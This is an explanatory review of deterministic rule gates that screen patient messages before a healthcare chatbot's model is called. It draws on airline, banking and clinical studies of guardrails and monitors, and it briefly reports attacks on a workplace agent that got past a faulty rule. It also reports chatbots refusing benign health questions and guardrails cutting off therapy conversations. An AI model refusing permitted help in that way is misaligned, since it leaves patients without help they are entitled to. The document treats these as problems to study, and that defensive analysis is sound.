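If 100 patients write that an elephant is sitting on their chest, a model that misses this wording 10% of the time will miss about 10 of them. A gate without a suitable pattern will miss all 100, and a patient who sends the message again will get the same result. Once someone adds the pattern, the gate will catch all 100. The keyword filter that stopped 26 of 50 unsafe dieting prompts was also deterministic, so it would let the other 24 through again.

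CareConnect's "guarantees" are therefore compatible with its 96% score on safety scenarios. Hasan and colleagues claim few misses "within the defined safety scope", and in practice the patterns define that scope. Madad also used fixed patterns to find forbidden phrases in models' answers, and estimated that the patterns caught 60–70% of violations.

Rules do better than language models when the facts are already in a fixed form. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares the two at choosing the scenario in a clinical guideline that fits a patient. The rules matched the expected scenario exactly in 79.9% of cases, and the best model configuration did so in 59.5%. For metastatic cancer the gap was wider, at 86.8% against 52.1%. The rules still chose a different scenario in about one case in five, and because they are deterministic, they would make the same choice on every run.

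A rule can also raise the same false alarm repeatedly. Reddy and colleagues wrote gates that checked the airline agent's proposed actions, and compared each rejection with the correct solution to the task. The gate for cancellations was right in all 161 of its rejections, but the gate for baggage changes, which was just as deterministic, was right in only 2 of 42.

The argument therefore supports using rules only for the messages they recognise, with another method for the rest. *ECHO* (2026) describes a health assistant built this way. Its rules intercept explicit crises in under a millisecond, and a learned classifier then sorts the less clear messages by intent. The classifier was 88.8% accurate on 2,537 Turkish health queries, so this second layer offers no guarantee either.

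### Replay, tests and logs

One advantage of a deterministic gate, even when its rules are imperfect, is that the operator can replay its decisions. If a family complains that the assistant sent a man with chest pain to a pharmacist, the operator can run his message through the rules that were in force that day and see which one produced the result. A language model may give a different answer when asked the same question again, or the provider may have withdrawn that version.

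Determinism makes regression tests simple. A developer keeps a file of messages with their correct verdicts, such as "I have crushing chest pain" with "escalate", and tests the gate on them after every change to the rules. One run is enough, because a second would give the same results. A test of a model needs repeated runs and a decision about how many failures to accept. Even if the gate passes every test, the result covers only the messages in the file.

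A gate can also log an exact reason for each verdict. The banking rules in de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González's study fill in a template that names the rule, the value it found and the threshold. One record explains that a case's information was only 0.112 complete, below the minimum of 0.15, and that further documents could resolve it. A model can write an explanation too, but nobody can be sure that the explanation describes how it reached its decision. An entry for the clinic's heart-pills message might look like this:

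```
time           2026-10-07 09:14:22
channel        WhatsApp
message        My chest hurts, can I take more of my heart pills?
session        patient, logged in, no earlier escalation
rule version   41
matches        chest pain (escalate), dose question (block)
verdict        escalate, decided by chest pain
reply          emergency directive, text version 7
```

The rules do not depend on the model's version. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this in *NOMOS* by applying the same ten rules for an airline agent's actions first to Gemma 4, a small Google model, and then to Llama 3.3. Without the rules, 86.9% of the changes Llama made to bookings broke the airline's policy. With them, 7.1% did, although Llama then made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

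Rules that check a model's actions may still suit one model better than another. When Reddy and colleagues used their gates with GPT-5.2, overall success rose, but the agent did worse on three of the tasks where a gate had rejected something. A gate in front of the model is less exposed to this problem because it checks patients' messages. The first messages don't depend on the model, although later ones may respond to its answers.

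Microsoft chose deterministic rules for similar reasons in a toolkit that checks the actions of AI agents before they take effect. *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision record dated 26 March, rules out using a language model to allow or deny an action. It cites reliable tests, audit trails, strict handling of failures and speed, since model-based checks add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Microsoft accepts that any interpretation of open text must then happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the rules.

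That trade-off is less of a problem for the toolkit than it would be for a healthcare gate, because an agent's action arrives as a named function with labelled values, while a patient's message is open text. Even for actions, some developers disagree with Microsoft. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a tool-call gate in which code first checks the proposed action against earlier results, and a judge model then answers questions about the policy and the conversation. A fixed rule combines the answers, much as in the healthcare designs where a model reads the message and rules determine the outcome.

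### Every path to the model

These advantages depend on every message passing through the gate, a property security engineers call complete mediation. CareConnect sends messages from web chat, WhatsApp and a voice interface to the same backend, so one set of rules can cover all three.

Other paths to the model are easier to overlook. A developer might add a feature that summarises patients' messages for staff and have it call the model directly. A patient might upload a photo of a handwritten note, which a text rule cannot read. Blocked or escalated messages can also reach the model later as part of the conversation history, unless the code leaves out both. A supplier can also open a path, and NEDA said this happened when Cass added generative answers to the Tessa chatbot.

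The safest arrangement is probably to give only the gate's code the password for the model service. A new feature that bypassed the gate would then fail as soon as its developer tried it, instead of calling the model unnoticed for months.

Replay also requires a complete record of what the gate used. The rule version should cover both the patterns and the normalisation code, since a change to either can alter a match. If a rule depends on a baby's age, the record must include the date. An operator who deletes messages after a month to protect patients' privacy can replay only the last month's verdicts.

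An example from Yu and colleagues shows why the session state belongs in the log. Their airline rules required the customer's confirmation before any booking, and each confirmation counted only once. A customer confirmed a booking, the gate allowed it, and the booking system rejected it because of a formatting error. When the agent tried the same booking again without asking the customer again, the gate blocked it. Someone who replayed the second attempt without a record that the agent had already used the confirmation would get the wrong verdict.

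### Speech recognition before the gate

Voice input weakens the argument for gates because speech recognition software is a learned model. CareConnect uses OpenAI's Whisper. The gate always returns the same result for the text "chest pain", but Whisper can transcribe a patient's spoken "chest pain" as "just pain".

The same words can also produce different transcripts when different people say them, or when one person says them in a quiet room and then on a bus. Errors may be more common in the calls that matter most, since a stroke can slur speech and a severe asthma attack can leave someone unable to finish a sentence. CareConnect's voice interface treats 1.5 seconds of silence as a pause. If a breathless patient stops for longer than that between "my chest" and "really hurts", the rules may receive two harmless fragments.

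The operator can still replay the transcript through the gate, but this only checks whether the gate handled the written words correctly. To find out whether the patient said something else, a person has to listen to the recording, so the operator would have to store it.

ECHO also estimates emotion, depression and pain from a patient's voice and passes these estimates to the model that writes the answer. A rule could also use them, for example by escalating when the pain estimate exceeds a threshold. The comparison would be deterministic, but its result would depend on a second learned model.

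An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by using the telephone keypad. If a recorded message asks callers to press 1 for a medical emergency, the code receives a 1 whatever the caller's accent. This helps only callers who recognise their own emergency and can press a key. For everyone else, the assistant could read back what it heard before continuing, although that takes time and relies on the caller to notice a mistake.

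### When the gate breaks

The gate can crash, time out or fail to load its rules. A fail-open system then sends the message to the model unchecked, while a fail-closed system does not call the model until the gate works again.

Reddy and colleagues made their airline gates fail-open. If a gate produced an error, the code recorded it and let the agent's action proceed, so that a programming mistake would not block legitimate work. That is a sensible choice for a simulation, where a wrong cancellation harms nobody. In a clinic, a patient with chest pain and a patient looking for a parking space would experience an outage very differently:

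| What fails | Chest-pain message | Parking question |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, in a fail-open system | The model answers and may or may not direct the patient to emergency services | Normal answer |
| Gate, in a fail-closed system | The outage reply | The outage reply |
| Model only | The emergency directive, as usual | An apology, or a prepared answer |

Failing open is more convenient for most patients, but it is dangerous because the assistant seems to work normally and nobody may notice that the emergency rules have stopped. The code should at least alert someone immediately when the gate fails.

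Failing closed prevents the model from generating an unchecked reply, but it doesn't otherwise help the patient. When the gate breaks, the code cannot tell which messages describe emergencies, so it has to send everyone the same text. A message that says only "Our assistant is temporarily unavailable" would leave a patient with chest pain waiting. The outage reply should begin with the emergency number and also include a crisis line and the clinic's phone number. The app should store this text separately from the gate, because the failure that stops the gate could otherwise stop the reply too.

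Unlike any check that needs a model, a gate can still send emergency directives when the model's provider has an outage, because the directives are fixed replies (last row of the table).

A single rule can fail by allowing an action or by blocking it, even while the rest of the gate keeps working. Yu and colleagues distinguish rules that forbid an action if a condition is met from rules that allow it only if a condition is met. If the fact needed to check the condition is missing, the first kind allows the action and the second kind blocks it. For example, a clinic might escalate any message about fever when the patient is under three months old. If the account has no date of birth, the rule won't match, and the model will answer the parent. The clinic can avoid this by escalating every fever message unless the record shows that the patient is three months or older.

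A rule that forbids an action can stay broken for a long time because it never produces an error. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a rule meant to keep a workplace assistant from contacting strangers checked a field called "recipient", which several of the tools did not have. The rule never stopped those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After the researchers corrected the rule, no attacks succeeded, but the assistant's success on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because much of its ordinary work also involved people and links that the user had not named.

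### Results from banking and airline simulations

No study compares a healthcare assistant with and without a gate in enough detail to test the argument from determinism. Studies in other fields come closer. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, of the bank Santander, compared a written policy in the prompt with a system that added rules around the model. They generated 300 synthetic cases for each condition, including credit applications and fraud alerts. In each case, the system had to approve, approve conditionally, escalate, defer or decline.

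In the first version, Llama read the policy and decided every case. In the second, seven rules ran before the model and made some of the decisions instead. One declined any case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7. An eighth rule could override the model afterwards. The second version also had three other controls, one of which rejected arguments that were too short or repetitive.

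| Result | Policy in the prompt | Rules and other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Deferrals that told a reviewer too little | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct decisions with information missing | 33.1% | 38.8% |

These results overstate the case for the rules. The cases were synthetic, and the researchers defined the correct decisions with another set of rules based on the same risk scores and flags. They also gave every rule-based deferral a perfect score for its explanation, reasoning that the template contained everything a reviewer needed. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote in the second version gave the reviewer too little information, so the model's own explanations did not improve. The first version deferred so few cases that the fall from 27.3% to 7.4% is not statistically significant.

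The rules alone cannot explain the rise in correct decisions either. They decided 32.7% of the cases. Even if all of those decisions were correct, the model must have been right in at least 86% of the remaining cases to reach 90.9% overall. With the policy in the prompt, it could have been right in at most 63% of them. The other controls must therefore have contributed substantially. The researchers switched off several parts of the system in turn, but they never switched off the rules that ran before the model.

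The table's last row shows what happened when the researchers removed information from the cases. The second version's explanations received their highest score, but most of its decisions were wrong. Its decisions scored badly partly because the correct answers dated from before the removal, so a sensible decision to wait for missing documents could count as an error. The result is still a warning to anyone who audits a gate, because a log entry can record the rule, the value and the threshold perfectly even when the decision is bad.

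The airline simulation isolates the effect of rules better, because Reddy and colleagues ran the same agent with and without them. Four gates checked each proposed change against the booking database. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. They also had access to these tasks when they wrote the gates, so the gain on new tasks might be smaller.

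In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, because the cancellation gate checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's claims. Without the gates, the agent succeeded at most once in 16 attempts.

That strength carries over to a healthcare gate only for facts the clinic has on record, such as whether a user has logged in or had an operation last week. The clinic has no record of whether a patient's chest hurts right now, so a rule must rely on the patient's words. Recovery from mistakes also differs, because an agent whose tool call is rejected receives the reason and can try something else, while a patient whose message is wrongly blocked before it reaches the model has to work out what to rephrase.

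### Who writes, checks and updates the rules

Turning a clinic's written policy into rules by hand takes time. Yu and colleagues at the Korean company Corners built a compiler called NOMOS that uses a language model to do most of this conversion before the system goes into use. NOMOS splits the policy into clauses, and the model proposes rules for each clause five times. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects faulty proposals and keeps those that won a majority of the five rounds. At run time, only the finished rules determine whether the assistant may call its language model.

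On a simulated airline's policy, this reduced 79 proposals to 10 rules. With the rules active, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made a third as many changes, but it completed at least as many tasks. For a retailer, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

The researchers also tested using a model as the verifier, which read the conversation before each change. This took 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations, and the conversations lasted 74% longer on average than with the compiled rules. The rules needed no model calls and took about three microseconds per decision. Neither method completed significantly more tasks than the other, but a locally run verifier was significantly worse than the rules at completing a task five times in a row.

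The faulty proposals show the risk of letting a model write rules. One required customers to prove their identity before the agent used any tool, including the two tools that check identity, so no conversation could have got past the first step. A clinic would make the same mistake if it blocked every message from users who had not logged in, including questions about how to log in. Faults of this kind affected 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones.

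Some errors appear only in use. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but replaying old conversations showed that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Another rule, which stopped changes to basic economy flights, also refused cabin upgrades that the policy allowed, and it stayed in use during the tests.

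The compiler also proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retailer's twelve, and a missing rule produces no error. More than half of the remaining retail violations fell under two clauses that had no rule. A person therefore has to check that each clause of the policy has a rule enforcing it.

People also have to settle what the policy means. When Yu and colleagues had a second model review 160 of the agent's changes, its verdicts matched those of their own checking program only about half the time. Some of the mismatches were the model's errors, but 24 were about whether one "yes" from a customer could cover several changes. If a clinic's policy is to call back "the same day," a clinician should decide what that means for a message sent at 11 p.m.

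NOMOS is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect its rules but not run the compiler. Its method would also solve only part of a healthcare gate's problem, because the compiler connects clauses to conditions that people have already programmed, such as "the cabin is basic economy". In a clinic, one of those conditions would be "the message mentions chest pain", and someone would still have to write the patterns to detect it.

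*Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026), a study of automatically written health summaries, suggests using models to help people build and audit deterministic software before its release. A clinic could ask a model for 200 ways patients might describe chest pain, have a clinician remove the unsuitable ones, and turn the rest into patterns and test messages for the gate. The gate would then make its decisions about real patients without using the model.

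After the launch, the clinic needs a named person who can change the rules and another who approves the changes. New wordings will turn up in missed emergencies, and phone numbers in the fixed replies will go out of date. A quick manual edit can do as much damage as a faulty compiler, so Yu and colleagues' gate repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads a rule file, whoever wrote it. A clinic's gate could run its test messages then too, and keep the previous version if any of them gets the wrong verdict.

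## The cost of a wrong verdict

A gate can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, and most rule changes that make one mistake rarer make the other more common. Because emergencies are rare among the messages a clinic receives, even a fairly accurate gate will raise more false alarms than correct ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that a gate escalates, and specificity is the share of all other messages that it does not escalate. Positive predictive value is the share of escalations that are real emergencies, and it depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common emergencies are.

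Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, 50 of which describe emergencies, and its gate has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

```
emergencies caught     50 × 0.90           = 45
emergencies missed     50 − 45             = 5
false alarms           9,950 × 0.03        = 298.5, about 299
share of alarms real   45 / (45 + 298.5)   = 13%
```

Someone who reads the alarms would find one real emergency in every seven or eight. A specificity of 97% sounds high, but the remaining 3% applies to 9,950 messages, while the 90% applies to only 50. If Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and p the share of messages that are emergencies, then

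```
share of alarms real = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))
```

The table changes one figure at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Change | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 5 | 299 | 13% |
| Sensitivity 98% | 49 | 1 | 299 | 14% |
| Specificity 99% | 45 | 5 | 100 | 31% |
| Specificity 99.9% | 45 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| 500 emergencies instead of 50 | 450 | 50 | 285 | 61% |

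Better sensitivity saves four people but hardly changes the proportion of alarms that are false, which depends mainly on specificity. The last row shows why a gate that works well on an urgent-care line may raise too many false alarms in a booking assistant.

A clinic can rarely improve sensitivity or specificity without worsening the other. If it broadens its patterns to raise sensitivity from 90% to 98%, specificity might fall from 97% to 94%. The gate would then catch 49 emergencies instead of 45 and raise 597 false alarms instead of 299, or about 75 extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught. If the clinic considers a missed emergency more than 75 times as bad as a false alarm, it should broaden the patterns. Most clinics would probably accept that tradeoff, as long as somebody still acts on every alarm.

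A patient's chance of getting at least one false alarm also rises with each message they send. Someone who sends ten ordinary messages to a gate with 97% specificity has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

### Alarms as staff hours

The cost to the clinic depends on the kind of escalation. An emergency directive takes no staff time, because the patient makes the call, but a mistaken one may send an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it. A handoff to a clinician takes time whether or not the alarm is real. If a nurse needs five minutes to read the conversation and decide what to do, which is an assumption, the alarms in the example cost:

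| Gate | Alarms | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 344 | 29 hours |
| 98% sensitivity, 94% specificity | 646 | 54 hours |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 55 | 5 hours |

If the 10,000 messages arrive over a 30-day month, the clinic has to pay someone to be available for all 720 hours, even though the 29 hours of work would take one nurse less than a week. The alarms come at about 11 a day, some of them at night, and a patient who has been promised a quick call can't wait for the morning shift.

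In a pilot by the mental health company Spring Health, 125 adults used a chatbot for two weeks while a learned classifier monitored the transcripts (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*). The company had set the classifier to be highly sensitive. It raised 10 alerts. A clinician reviewed each one within two hours, and none required a phone call to the user. The five alerts about self-harm came from people who had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or had said that they felt like a burden. If each review took five minutes, all 10 would have taken 50 minutes, but clinicians had to be on call throughout the study.

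Users exchanged a median of 157 messages with the chatbot, or very roughly 20,000 in all. A gate with 97% specificity would have raised about 600 false alarms on that many messages, so the classifier, with ten alerts, did far better than the example. Its task was also easier, because Graupensperger and colleagues excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm. There may have been no real emergencies to find, so the ten alerts cannot show how many a classifier would miss.

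### What each mistake does to people

When the gate misses an emergency, the message goes to the model as routine. A man with chest pain might get an appointment for Tuesday and wait for it, although the model may still detect the emergency.

A false alarm can be nearly harmless or quite harmful, depending on what the patient receives. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (2026) describes an assistant for people awaiting surgery. A learned classifier sends clinical questions to a set of fixed answers and small talk to a generative model. It sometimes classified "Are you available at the end of this month?" as a clinical question, which the developers accepted because the error only made the conversation less natural. They worried more about the opposite error, which occurred when the classifier labeled a question about numbness in the tongue or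 lips as small talk, so that it would have bypassed the fixed answers.

In that design the cautious route still leads to an answer, whereas a gate's cautious route leads to a refusal or an instruction to call an ambulance, which is worse for the patient when the gate is wrong. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), a study of chatbots' advice on mouth ulcers, treats needless emergency escalation as potentially unsafe, just like false reassurance.

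False alarms can also cause misses. A nurse who has read six harmless alerts in a row may skim the seventh, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Suppose the broader patterns double the nurses' workload, and as a result they overlook one real alarm in ten. The gate would still escalate 49 emergencies, but the nurses would respond to only about 44, one fewer than with the narrower patterns. The comparison of 75 false alarms with one miss therefore holds only if staff act on every alarm. Emergency directives avoid this problem because no nurse has to read them first, though patients who get several needless ones may start ignoring them too.

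### What people do after a refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied how refusals feel to people who use language models for mental health support. They surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. When one man told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder who was reading his messages. A simple rule for alcohol could easily have made the same mistake.

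A woman said she felt ashamed when a chatbot told her a subject was inappropriate. She was also reluctant to call 988, the US crisis line, because she feared a police visit and had once found that the line checked her location. One professional thought a hopeless person might take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT directed him to professional help but later decided it had been right.

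Participants rated the effects of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the short term, which is slightly harmful, and 4.07 for the long term, which is roughly neutral. Participants were rating scenarios that the researchers had drawn from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post bad experiences, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves. The study therefore shows how refusals can hurt people, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

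The interviews also suggest better wording for fixed replies. Users preferred refusals that attributed the problem to the program's limits over ones that implied they had done something wrong, and several wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. A gate can do both with approved text such as "I may have misread your message. Do you need urgent help right now?"

The best evidence on how users act after a refusal, rather than how they feel, comes from general chatbots. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used large public chat logs to compare what users did next when a language model refused a request in one conversation and answered a nearly identical one in another. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance that users sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

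Other users try again, and a reworded message might get past the gate. In a group of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. The parent who asked for the "maximum dose" of paracetamol might next ask "how much can I give him?", and if no pattern covers that wording, the gate will let through a request it had correctly blocked. The session state could count blocked attempts so that the assistant offers to connect the user to a person after the second one.

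Kireyev's logs are in English and come mostly from enthusiasts and people testing the models, so the percentages may not apply to patients. Leaving a conversation also means something different in healthcare. A patient may stop typing to call an ambulance, as intended, after an emergency directive, or may have given up on getting help after a mistaken block.

A clinic can't simply copy Kireyev's method either, because it needs similar messages with different outcomes, and a deterministic gate always gives identical messages the same result. Comparing blocked conversations with allowed ones would be misleading, because people who send risky messages tend to leave earlier regardless. For one model, Koala-13B, the raw difference of 21 points shrank to about 3 after Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked. But a clinic could randomly assign one of two approved replies to blocked messages and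 compare how many patients then contact the pharmacist. That would test the wording without letting any more messages through to the model.

### The Duke study of checks on a model's answers

The most detailed measurements of rule-based checks in healthcare come from Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran at Duke University. Their August 2026 preprint, *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tests five sets of rules that they call gates. All five filter the model's output after the call, rather than deciding whether to make the call. The results are still relevant to gates that make that decision, because they show what happens when a system replaces risky answers with a fixed message.

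The model had to attach a "safety card" to each answer, a form on which it declared what kind of advice it was giving, how confident it was and what information was missing. The five sets of rules then ran in order:

1. Schema rules checked that the card was complete and readable.
2. Authority rules kept diagnoses and treatment recommendations from patients. Text patterns also looked for undeclared ones, such as a drug dose in an answer labelled as general education.
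3. Completeness rules stopped the model from recommending treatment when it had declared that information was missing.
4. Tool rules checked that any record the model had opened belonged to the right patient.
5. Consistency rules compared answers to paired versions of a case. Removing information, for example, should not make the advice more specific.

The code immediately blocked an answer about the wrong patient. For most other violations, it sent the model instructions for fixing the answer and allowed up to two retries, then escalated the answer if it still broke a rule. Block took precedence over escalate. The reverse order suits a gate, but the order mattered less here because both verdicts produced the same message, such as "Please consult your healthcare provider".

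The researchers tested five models on 200 synthetic cases and 200 cases based on hospital records. They scored each system with and without handoff. With handoff, the fixed message replaced every answer the rules had blocked or escalated. Without handoff, they scored the original answer as if the user had received it. The table shows the results on the synthetic cases for the version they recommend, which gives the model extra guidance when it repairs an answer.

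| Model | Violations with no checks | Violations with handoff | Answers delivered with handoff | Violations without handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

With handoff, violations reached users in at most 6% of cases for every model and version tested, and at most 4% in the main results. Without handoff, the abstract gives a range of 0 to 50%, but this leaves out the worst results. Qwen's rate was 79.5% with plain repair and 82% when the rules only detected violations without asking for repairs.

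Without handoff, the result depended largely on whether a model could repair its own answers. Sonnet repaired 21 of 22 answers on the synthetic cases with plain repair, while Qwen repaired 5 of 103. Qwen often failed because it couldn't fill in the card properly. Llama repaired most of the answers it was allowed to retry, but the rules had blocked many others outright.

A larger test used 2,935 cases from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama broke the rules in 24.9% of these cases with no checks, in 2.4% with repair but no handoff, and in none with handoff. Further training on safety examples made the small Llama break the rules more often, because it damaged the model's ability to produce the card. With the checks and handoff on, the violation rate stayed near zero.

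No clinician received any of these handoffs. A fixed message stood in for the clinician, so the low rates show that the code replaced the text, but not that anyone would have helped the patient in time. Wu and colleagues consider escalation rates of 20–30% tolerable as long as staff are available. At those rates, 10,000 messages would produce 2,000 to 3,000 alarms, which would take staff 167 to 250 hours at five minutes each. They acknowledge that weaker models could cause alert fatigue, but they did not measure it.

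### Counting a deferral as a success

An emergency physician also reviewed 50 results from the larger test without knowing the rules' verdicts. The rules had allowed 30 of the answers and intercepted the other 20, for which the physician saw only the fixed message.

The physician judged none of the 20 intercepted results potentially harmful, but all 20 lacked critical information. Of the 30 allowed answers, 5 were potentially harmful, including 2 that were potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. The rules check an answer's declarations and wording, not its medical accuracy, so they could not have caught these errors.

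One physician judged five of 30 answers potentially harmful, or about 17% (95% confidence interval 7% to 34%). If those 30 were typical, about 480 of the roughly 2,876 answers delivered in the test were potentially harmful, although the official violation rate was 0.0%. A single physician's review of 30 answers is weak evidence for this estimate, but even the low end of the interval would mean about 210 potentially harmful answers.

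The review can't show whether the rules should have intercepted the 20 answers, because the physician never saw the model's original text. Some of those answers may have been good, in which case the rules replaced useful advice with a message that told the patient almost nothing.

Any system can achieve a low violation rate if a deferral counts as a success. In another Duke test, the small version of Llama answered 1,000 difficult medical questions written by physicians. With the checks on, its violation rate was 0.0%, but the rules let through only 9.8% of its answers. Further training raised that share to 64.3% while the violation rate stayed at 0.0%. That is a large difference for patients, and the violation rate does not measure it. CareConnect's 144 out of 150 has a similar weakness, because those scenarios mostly tested whether the assistant would stop.

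*Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health Chatbot* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps patients with needs such as housing and was designed to end the conversation if a user mentioned suicide or violence at home. Because it stayed polite, it was "safe" by the usual standards for language models. The researchers judged the word misleading and renamed the scoring category to describe whether the chatbot recognised emergencies. Ending a conversation can itself cause harm. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026), a review of 27 studies in mental healthcare, cites one in which guardrails harmed users by cutting off therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

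An evaluation of a gate should score the assistant's reply against what the patient needed. Telling someone with signs of a stroke to ask a pharmacist is a missed emergency, even though the model never ran, and telling someone with a parking question to call an ambulance is a false alarm. An evaluation that records only whether unsafe text reached the user would miss both errors.

### The Woebot trial

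Woebot Health tested its safeguards in a randomized trial. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions of the company's self-help chatbot for two weeks in late 2023. One version used only scripted rules, while the other used OpenAI models, mainly text-davinci-003, to write some of the replies.

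In both versions, a learned classifier checked everything users typed for clear intent to harm themselves or others, or recent harmful acts. If it found any, the chatbot offered a list of helplines, and in the generative version the message did not go to the language model. The classifier is an input judge with a fixed reply, so it works as a gate without written rules. A second classifier detected off-topic messages. The prompts also prohibited the model from diagnosing or giving medical advice, and code checked its output for banned words and formatting errors.

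Two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated texts and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They noted four other unwanted replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth, sent to a user who said only that they were "hungover", suggested that drinking can mean having a good time and creating memories. It broke none of the predefined rules, but it could have harmed someone with a drinking problem.

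No participant had a serious adverse event or an adverse event related to the app. But when no events occur among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the rule of three), which is 3.7% for the 81 people who used the generative version. The trial also excluded anyone who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, the people for whom a missed message would be most dangerous.

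The published results also don't show how accurate the classifier was. In the generative group, it flagged no messages from 61 participants, one message from each of 15, and two from each of 2. The last count should probably be 5, since the paper gives that group as 6% and the three counts add up to only 78 of the 81 participants. About a quarter of the participants would then have had at least one message flagged. That seems high for a group screened in this way, and may mean that the classifier raised many false alarms or that the screening missed people at risk. Campellone and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the generated texts, but they do not report how many flags were correct or how many worrying messages went unflagged.

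Most of the researchers worked for Woebot Health. Both groups had the same classifier, so the trial could not measure its effect. The researchers suggest testing each safeguard separately.

### What a fair test includes

A fair test of a gate needs both messages that it should stop and messages that it should let through. *MAGR-TCM* (2026), which describes a consultation system for gynaecology in traditional Chinese medicine, compares that system with three others that could not raise an alarm. All three had a specificity of 100%, which the paper points out is meaningless in a system that never raises an alarm. Reddy and Reddy published results only for dangerous messages, which don't show how often a gate stops safe ones.

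For a clinic's booking assistant, the test might include messages like these:

| Kind of message | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain emergency | I have crushing chest pain | Escalate |
| Paraphrase | Feels like someone is standing on my chest | Escalate |
| Another language | Me duele el pecho y no puedo respirar | Escalate |
| Emergency with a reassuring detail | My chest hurts but my blood pressure was fine this morning | Escalate |
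| Emergency that contains a negation | No fever, but my chest really hurts | Escalate |
| Denied symptom | No chest pain since the operation, can I move my check-up? | Allow |
| Alarming word in a routine question | Which floor is the chest clinic on? | Allow |
| Ordinary request | Can I come in on Tuesday instead? | Allow |

A cautious clinic might choose to escalate a symptom that the patient denies having. It should decide that before the test and count the extra alarms as a drawback of the choice.

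The test should include a reassuring detail, such as normal examination findings, because this has caused a commercial system to fail. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) includes a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. OpenAI's health assistant showed a crisis message in all 16 responses when the case contained no examination findings, and in none of 16 when the researchers added normal findings.

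A deterministic gate needs only one run per message, so the effort should go into collecting different wordings. People who have not seen the rules should write them, or the test will mostly contain phrases that the rules already cover. The clinic should also report each language separately. If a gate catches 95% of emergencies in English but only 40% in Arabic, and one test message in ten is in Arabic and the rest are in English, the overall rate is still 89.5%.

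The test needs thousands of ordinary messages, which are easy to collect from past bookings. With only 1,000, a gate with 99% specificity would raise about 10 false alarms and one with 99.9% about 1, and chance could make it hard to tell them apart. Emergencies are so rare that testers have to include more than would occur naturally, which distorts the share of alarms that are real. If half the test messages were emergencies, 97% of the alarms from the gate in the opening example would be real, instead of 13%. The clinic should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity in the test, then use the formula to calculate the share of real alarms for its own mix of messages.

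Someone also has to decide which verdicts are correct, and experts disagree. In *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (2026), Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues asked four specialists which messages from people recovering from addiction should trigger a safety message. The specialists tolerated different levels of risk, and the team settled on the more cautious approach. But each specialist judged a different set of 50 messages, so the study can't show how often two specialists would have disagreed about the same message. At least two clinicians should label every test message independently, and the clinic should publish how often they agreed.

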